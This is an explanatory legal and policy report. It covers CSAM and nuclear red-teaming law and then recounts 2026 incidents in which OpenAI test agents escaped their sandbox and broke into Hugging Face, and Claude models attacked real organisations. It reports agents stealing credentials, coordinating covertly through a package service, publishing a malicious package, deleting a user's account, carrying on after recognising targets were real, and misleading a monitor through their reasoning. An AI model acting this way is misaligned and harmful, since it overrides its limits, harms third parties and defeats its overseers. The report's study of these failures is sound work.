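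Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders ignore such limits. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said its staff would do more of this research themselves if they knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can legally hold the material.

Interviews can't show how many dangerous models testers would have caught under a clearer law. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law for tests they didn't run. But developers' accounts fit the finding. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test only stand-in concepts and others avoid the subject. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts do test for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details.

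### American proposals

A company's promise not to sue is not a defense to a criminal charge, so Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments might need to protect this kind of testing by statute. Pfefferkorn prefers a short, narrow federal law and has suggested restricting it to a company's employees and contractors, so that an offender couldn't escape prosecution by claiming to be a researcher.

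The alternatives are weaker. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order, but either would be as easy to withdraw as the department's 2022 policy on good-faith hacking. A company could also negotiate privately with the department, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work for the industry as a whole.

She repeated the call in *The New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Newser reports that she asked Congress for immediate hearings and a safe harbour for responsible testing. Grok is an awkward example because users were getting the images in public, so xAI didn't need an illegal test to discover the problem. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a Pixel Envy blog post about her article, objects that the industry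 has misused the term "red teaming".

OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures to enable a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its possession law. Such exemptions remove the risk of prosecution under that state's possession law, but they don't bind federal prosecutors, and a company that tests across the country would need to check every state's law. In July 2026, Kale and colleagues were still asking policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to test models directly.

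### Britain's testing defence

British law is stricter than US law about invented images. It covers realistic pseudo-photographs and some drawings and other non-photographic images, whether or not they show a real child. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explores this difference for forensic investigators. A legitimate reason can sometimes be a defence to possessing such an image, but not to making one, and generating an image counts as making it.

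On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a way round this for approved testers. In a letter to the opposition's Lord Davies that day, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tried to test models (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill covered CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as well as text such as advice on grooming a child.

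Ministers can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, Britain's reporting hotline, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). They may also authorise officials, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Nothing in the Act excludes universities or specialist testing firms, but good faith alone does not protect an ordinary researcher.

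The bill became law in April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 has been in force since 29 June, but it only lets ministers create the defence by regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve those regulations, and a minister must then authorise the particular tester. Until both steps are complete, a company that runs the test can still commit an offence.

The regulations may let ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, charge fees, and punish breaches with a criminal fine. The Act leaves the conditions to be settled later. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also planned an expert group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing. Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations, which makes it quicker to add a tester but leaves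 the choice to ministers.

The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by August. It has defences for the intelligence agencies, the regulator Ofcom and people preventing or investigating crime. The testing defence is meant to let other approved organisations hold such a tool to study it, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet.

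The Act permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that doesn't want to know what testing would find can choose not to apply. When the government announced the change, some campaigners said more was needed, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. An authorised British team would need American legal advice before testing a model on servers in the United States, because the British defence doesn't apply there.

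### Indirect tests and what they miss

Most teams have to use lawful substitutes. One is to check separately whether a model can depict children in ordinary scenes and whether it can depict adult nudity. Thorn thinks a model that can do both can probably combine them. The test is legal and takes few resources, but many general image models would fail it, and it doesn't show whether a finished product's filters would block the combination.

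Filtering one of the two concepts out of the training data may not solve the problem. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using eyeglasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity. After automated filters had removed about 94 per cent of the images of children, the models could still produce a child wearing glasses.

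Kale and colleagues trained small models on photographs of faces. Some showed blond people without glasses and others showed people with glasses who weren't blond, but none showed a blond person with glasses. When the training data included 750 pictures of people with glasses, about 0.1 per cent of outputs combined the two features. With 1,000, the figure was 1.5 per cent.

Those figures measure how often the combination appears without steering. In a second experiment, with black hair instead of blond, the researchers steered the model towards the combination and got it 9 per cent of the time with only 64 pictures of glasses, and 27 per cent with 250. The change of hair colour makes the comparison imperfect, but the gap is large. An auditor who samples ordinary outputs could easily conclude that a model can't produce something a determined user could get from it. These were small models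 that produced low-resolution faces, so it is uncertain how far this applies to large commercial models.

Another indirect method is to check the training data against lists of known abuse images. Hotlines compute a fingerprint, or hash, for each confirmed image, and developers can compare these hashes with those of their own files without looking at an illegal picture. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford found abuse images this way in a dataset used to train popular image models.

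A hash list contains only images that somebody has already found and confirmed, so a match is strong evidence of abuse material, but the lack of a match is not strong evidence that an image is lawful. Developers also use classifiers, programs designed to recognise new abuse images, but these make mistakes. Even if the training data contained no abuse images, a model might still generate them by combining lawful pictures of children with lawful adult material.

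Websites that host models can use the same technique to block known model files that offenders have adapted for this purpose. An ordinary cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so a trivial change to the file defeats it. Compiling a list of these files can also require visiting criminal sites, which carries legal and psychological risks.

Kale and colleagues propose developing audits that examine a model's internal processing and stop before it completes an image. This is promising because nobody would have to see or keep the result. But researchers would still need to confirm that the internal signal corresponds to the forbidden output, which requires a test that only law enforcement may run.

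Companies rarely publish how they test for CSAM. Kale and colleagues checked the public safety documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on CSAM, and five of the 14 had no public safety document. Companies may have privately run careful indirect tests on some of the others, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

### Nuclear weapons information

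Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the information, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, the Act would restrict a correct, still-secret design detail even if a chatbot had derived it from public physics papers.

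Courts have barely tested that reading. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

The law on nuclear secrets is also less absolute than the law on CSAM. The main offences are acquiring or passing on the information with intent to harm the United States, and passing it on with reason to believe that it will cause harm. A tester who receives a suspicious answer has not necessarily committed a crime, but would be unwise to publish it or email it to colleagues for a second opinion.

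A company without cleared experts can't easily grade a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, because the correct answers are classified. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Government specialists could question the model and judge its answers without giving the company classified information.

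In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the partners had also built a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. The underlying assessment is secret, so the public can't check it, which is a real drawback. But the arrangement let people who were already allowed to hold the results run the test. The United States has no equally good arrangement for CSAM, because the hotline may store the images but can't test whether a model generates them.

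### Whether to widen the exemptions

The case for a wider exemption is that indirect tests can't show whether a safeguard works against the request it is meant to stop. Tens of millions of people use the major models. Offenders will try the direct request whether or not the developer has, so a law that stops only careful developers from testing it gives children little protection.

A legal safe harbour for direct testing also has risks. Every test may create new abuse material, possibly with the likeness of a real victim. The images could leak, and looking at them can cause testers lasting psychological harm. An offender might seek a testing job or contract for the immunity. Pfefferkorn has also met resistance in Congress from people who see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

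These objections are strong against a general good-faith defence like the one that suits ordinary security research, because a later finding of bad faith can't undo the creation of an image. They are weaker against authorising a few named organisations in advance to run automated tests on isolated machines and export only the counts. Britain's Act allows for something like this, although its value will depend on the conditions ministers set in the regulations.

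Even a good exemption would have limited effect. Most AI-generated abuse images come from open models, according to Kale and colleagues, and offenders retrain these models on their own computers. Testing would help most before a developer publishes a model's weights, while the developer can still withhold them.

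## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. The agents chose this target themselves, whereas people chose the targets in the tests described so far. They acted without instructions from OpenAI or permission from Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime.

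### The test and the warning signs

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs tests like this to learn which safeguards a model needs before release, and it switches off the filters that normally block hacking because they would hide what the model can do. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

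The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it had an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. The agents found unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They also used the service as a message board to share tools and stolen passwords. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents coordinated this way, although they were supposed to work separately.

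This was not the first escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run that is using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
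| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the package service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert about agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. |
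| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility publicly. |

The agents got through the rebuilt service less than 47 hours after it came online. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but its incident-response leaders had not realized that the agents were communicating with each other.

Much of this history rests on OpenAI's own account. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

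### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, counted more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), refined this to about 17,600 actions and put the time inside its systems at roughly two and a half days. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

The two companies' dates are consistent but mark different events. Hugging Face counts more than four days, from 9 to 13 July, because it starts with the agents' activity on a third party's machines. Its animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows the first actions confined to an outside code sandbox. OpenAI's report identifies a sandbox that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal settings to early on 11 July, about 2.4 days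 before Hugging Face's count ends on the afternoon of 13 July. Accounts that describe an attack lasting hours, or less than two days, are wrong.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file related to the tests. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. On 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

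The agents also used other people's accounts, and OpenAI (2026) later reported four of them, each on a different outside service. The agents used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Modal's customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, and Modal said its own platform had not been compromised.

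The agents copied some private data into public Hugging Face datasets, partly in encrypted form, so that other agents could collect it. They also left keys to OpenAI's package service in a part of its storage that anyone on the internal network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model found those keys and used them to regain administrator access.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The investigators then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from reaching other companies. The Tübingen team had not taken this precaution with the hidden reasoning it decoded.

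### Who discovered the break-in

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. California has since alleged that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The technical report supports an account between these two.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to an outside account where agents had been storing files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported this, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had noticed that its agents were misbehaving, but it needed Hugging Face's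 evidence to confirm where they had been.

OpenAI was slow to notice the link between its agents and the break-in, but disclosed it quickly once it had. Twelve days passed between the agents' escape on 8 July and the call that identified them, and by then Hugging Face had reported the crime to the FBI.

### Whether anyone meant to break in

The CFAA's first question, whether the owner permitted the access, is easy to answer because Hugging Face had authorised none. The word "intentionally" is harder to apply. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

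OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test against practice targets. The agents selected Hugging Face, but an AI agent is not a person a court can convict. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read something like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his testimony and several opposing views.

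Ohm's comparison explains why the outcome seems wrong to many people, but it assumes the point in dispute. American law can hold a company criminally responsible for an employee's acts partly because the employee has a guilty state of mind, which the law attributes to the employer. When an agent commits the act, there is no such employee, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had the intent.

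Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. The department's guidance supports him, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew on 11 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

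Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that a company could plead ignorance after the first such incident, but not after the third or fourth. His argument is persuasive about carelessness but weaker as proof of intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that they are in a particular company's servers. The case for intent would be far stronger against an employee who saw them there and let the run continue. In OpenAI's account, the on-call advice of 27 June comes closest to this, but the on-call staff had seen agents moving around OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI was entitled to permit.

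### Recklessness and the Morris worm

Some lawyers see a way round the problem in another part of the CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B), which mentions recklessness. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that this section could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside. That is a fair description of ExploitGym. But recklessness is only half of what the section requires, as a comparison with the neighbouring provisions shows.

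| Provision of section 1030 | What the person must do deliberately | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | They obtain information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Send a program, code or command | They cause damage and mean to |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access a computer without authorisation | They cause damage recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access a computer without authorisation | They cause damage and loss, even by accident |

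Subsection (a)(5)(B) requires intentional access and reckless damage. If a prosecutor cannot prove that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face, the charge fails even if OpenAI was reckless.

Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), which is the closest precedent but also shows the gap. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself across the early internet. He had not meant it to do harm, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. He argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the law at the time required intent only for the access.

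The decision shows that a person can be guilty of hacking through software that acts without further instructions. It doesn't solve the problem of missing intent, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers. The other case in the alert, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation. Porsche allegedly damaged customers' cars by accident with a software update, but it sent the update to those cars on purpose.

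OpenAI meant to attack only practice machines it was allowed to attack, so it had no unlawful intent to transfer to the break-in at Hugging Face. A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI still ran software in order to break into computers, and that it hardly matters which ones, since criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one target to another. For example, someone who shoots at one person and hits another is still guilty, but in that case shooting at the intended victim was already a crime.

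If a court did get past this point, there would be substantial evidence of recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over the package service by July, and it restarted the tests two days after discovering the takeover. In its defence, it had rebuilt the service, removed the shared password and blocked the known weaknesses, and the agents then found a new weakness. Its leaders' failure to understand the message board also helps its defence, because people can't consciously ignore a risk they haven't recognised.

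Experts disagree about how unusual the test was. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calling it "totally normal", although he thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world completely. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey called it "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Both spoke on or before 22 July, weeks before OpenAI published the earlier warnings, which make its conduct look worse.

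Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards, what risks they considered and which barriers they relied on. Such a record could defeat a claim of recklessness, or prove one if it showed that staff had identified the danger and gone ahead without dealing with it.

The damage requirement is probably the easiest to satisfy. The agents created new workloads in Hugging Face's systems and modified a private code repository, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines.

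### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, five weeks before the break-in. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It specifically mentions using AI agents to take information that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the risk for companies that test models with reduced safeguards. It may make prosecutors more willing to open an investigation, but a president cannot remove intent from the definition of a crime. Its wording also fits a criminal who uses an agent as a tool better than it fits a laboratory that loses control of one. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers, which is cheating but hardly a criminal purpose in itself.

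As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff. Congress has so far mostly asked questions. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The position in Britain

Britain's Computer Misuse Act leaves a similar gap. The basic offence in section 1 requires a person to intend to secure access that they know is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intention seems to be missing in this case, and that the Act is harder to apply to a company that was careless in designing or containing a system.

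Section 3 of the Act covers recklessness, but it has the same structure as the American provision. A person can be guilty of recklessly impairing a computer only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. An OpenAI engineer who believed the agents were attacking practice machines would not have known that the attack was unauthorised.

Mishcon de Reya asks whether the criminal law should also cover anyone who, through negligence or recklessness, lets loose a system that can do serious damage online. An offence that broad could discourage the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous. A narrower version could apply to anyone who runs a hacking test on a capable model without reasonable isolation and monitoring. It would target the decision people made, without treating them as if they had chosen the victim. Bailey is doubtful about rewriting the CFAA for agents, because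 such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A duty to contain hacking tests could meet that objection, because it could apply equally to older kinds of self-spreading programs.

### Civil claims and California's lawsuit

A civil claim under the CFAA also requires a violation of the act, so it has the same problem with intent. A negligence claim would not require intent, but Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care and caused it a loss. The warnings from May to July would help it prove carelessness. The duty is less certain because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between strangers, although OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so they were not quite strangers. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face's own security flaws contributed to the loss.

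Hugging Face has publicly cooperated with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, contributed a friendly quotation to OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for security work. Other parties filed the lawsuits against OpenAI. One suit, filed by September, asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the ground that OpenAI is responsible for their conduct (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

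California's case is more formidable. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

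Neither of California's claims requires proof that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, and the unfair-competition claim concerns what OpenAI told people about its testing. A break-in at one company would be weak evidence of a public nuisance, so the other incidents matter. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and it has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

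The state wants an injunction, the profits from the alleged practices, and $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total only $200,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every misled user. The injunction probably matters more, because it could let a judge supervise how OpenAI contains its tests.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its technical report and stronger safeguards. Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own, which gives some support to the point about other laboratories, but this is not much of a defence because OpenAI had seen warning signs in its own work.

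### The duty to tell victims and authorities

Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report a breach. This makes sense after an ordinary intrusion, because nobody expects the intruder to report it. It works badly when a reputable company discovers that its own agents have accessed another organisation's records and the victim hasn't noticed.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to notify people of a serious breach of data it holds, but the government could not assess this breach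 until it learned of it.

The three-month gap may combine slow detection and slow notice. If OpenAI found the breach only in September, while going through old logs, its monitoring was poor but its notice may have been prompt. If it found the breach in July, the delay is much harder to excuse. Any deadline that runs from discovery should therefore come with a duty to keep and review logs, so that a company doesn't get more time by looking less carefully.

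California's AI safety law, SB 53, instead requires a large developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind.

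The conclusion is probably right, but the second reason is overstated. The exclusion belongs to one part of the definition, which covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It applies only when an evaluation is designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not attempts to defeat OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it argued that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that the break-in did not reveal a materially greater risk of catastrophe, though a regulator could reasonably disagree with either.

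The gap in SB 53 made little difference to the disclosure in July, because OpenAI went public the day after it found the link. A broader law might have mattered more for the earlier escapes. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, so a 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen about 10 June, a month before the break-in. For the takeover discovered on 5 July, however, the deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the agents had left Hugging Face. Such reports also go to the state, which has no obvious way of knowing whom to warn.

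The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to make a first report to the EU's AI Office after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The White House task force's instruction to disclose security incidents came in October 2026, too late to apply to this case.

American negligence law may also require a warning, because people who create a danger must generally take reasonable care to limit it. A company whose agents hold someone else's passwords would then have to tell the owner at once. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face on 20 July, before it was sure that its agents were responsible.

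California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the state's complaint, OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

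## Anthropic, Irregular and three organisations entered by mistake

OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to leave their sandbox, whereas Claude could reach the internet because someone had left the test machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the first account. A longer assessment in September corrected parts of it and added a fourth incident.

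### The exercise and the misunderstanding

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer and find a piece of text, the flag, that the organisers have hidden there. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI developers, built the scenarios and the machines. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its commercial models.

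Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Most of its hacking tests run on closed networks, and it thought these did too. It blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about the open connection until July. Neither has explained exactly what the misunderstanding was.

The false statement probably made matters worse. A model told it is offline has some reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the exercise, especially since test builders often add realistic details. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

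### The company with the wrong name

In one scenario, Irregular's invented company had almost the same name as a real one with a live website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the intended target, searched for anything else belonging to the company, and attacked the real company.

The July post says the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's September assessment describes worse behaviour in the run it studied most closely. The model downloaded the email addresses of all the users (433, by its count), retrieved chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

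In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic later replayed the moment of discovery with different evidence. With the evidence unchanged, the model acted against the site in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference (67 per cent). Prohibitions worked much better. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read and changed nothing. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the figure to zero.

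### The package that ran on 15 systems

Claude Mythos 5 had to attack a different fictional company, whose setup instructions required staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company to install it, but the model was using the real PyPI.

The model needed an email address to open an account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package it published stayed online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

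Anthropic counts only that company among the three affected organisations, although the malicious code also ran on 14 other systems. Fortunately, the owners of those systems apparently expected hostile software, but anyone else who installed the package during that time would have run the same code.

Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

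In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and considers this incident the most worrying.

### The model that stopped

The third incident involved an internal research model. Its target was set to run for only 24 hours, and the test environment shut it down while the model was midway through its task. The model searched for the target, reached the internet and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, using SQL injection and credentials from an exposed debugging page. It also downloaded files and installed a remote-control script.

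The model then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. The July post treated this as encouraging. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but nobody could have relied on it to do so.

Another experiment suggests that letting the model stop is a simple precaution. Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where the target disappeared.

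### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them led to break-ins:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004 per cent, or one run in 23,501

This rate is low, but developers run these tests in large numbers. Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release. If each run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 35 per cent over 10,000 runs and about 88 per cent over 50,000.

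Four of the six runs came from the scenario with the real company's name, so that scenario was probably much more dangerous than the average rate per run suggests. The rate also leaves out the size of the harm. A single run exposed the email addresses of hundreds of people who had never agreed to take any risk.

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found another incident in a set that its first, AI-assisted search had missed. In a run from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model then entered a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

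Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It flagged those with any sign of internet access, such as a public web address, and had Claude review the resulting 9.2 million. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. NIST similarly found it useful to start with "overzealous" AI reviewers and remove the false alarms afterwards.

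However, a model that reviews another can be misled by the other model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Reviewers should therefore check the actions and network records separately from the model's reasoning.

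### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* followed on 14 August. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta had by then reported that one of its models had also broken into a real company with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident in Irregular's tests.

Irregular says that it normally checks whether an invented name belongs to a real company or website, but that it missed this one through "human oversight" because the domain was not widely known. It also says that the instructions gave the target's internal addresses and never told the models to attack the real site. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the prompts set no limits, because giving a model an address to start from doesn't forbid it to go elsewhere.

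Irregular also argues that its customers' disclosures concern one underlying issue in a single scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". This fits the name clash but not the PyPI package or the network scan, which came from different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. He also notes that Irregular gives no dates or named owners for its corrective measures. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were told, but does not say who told them or when.

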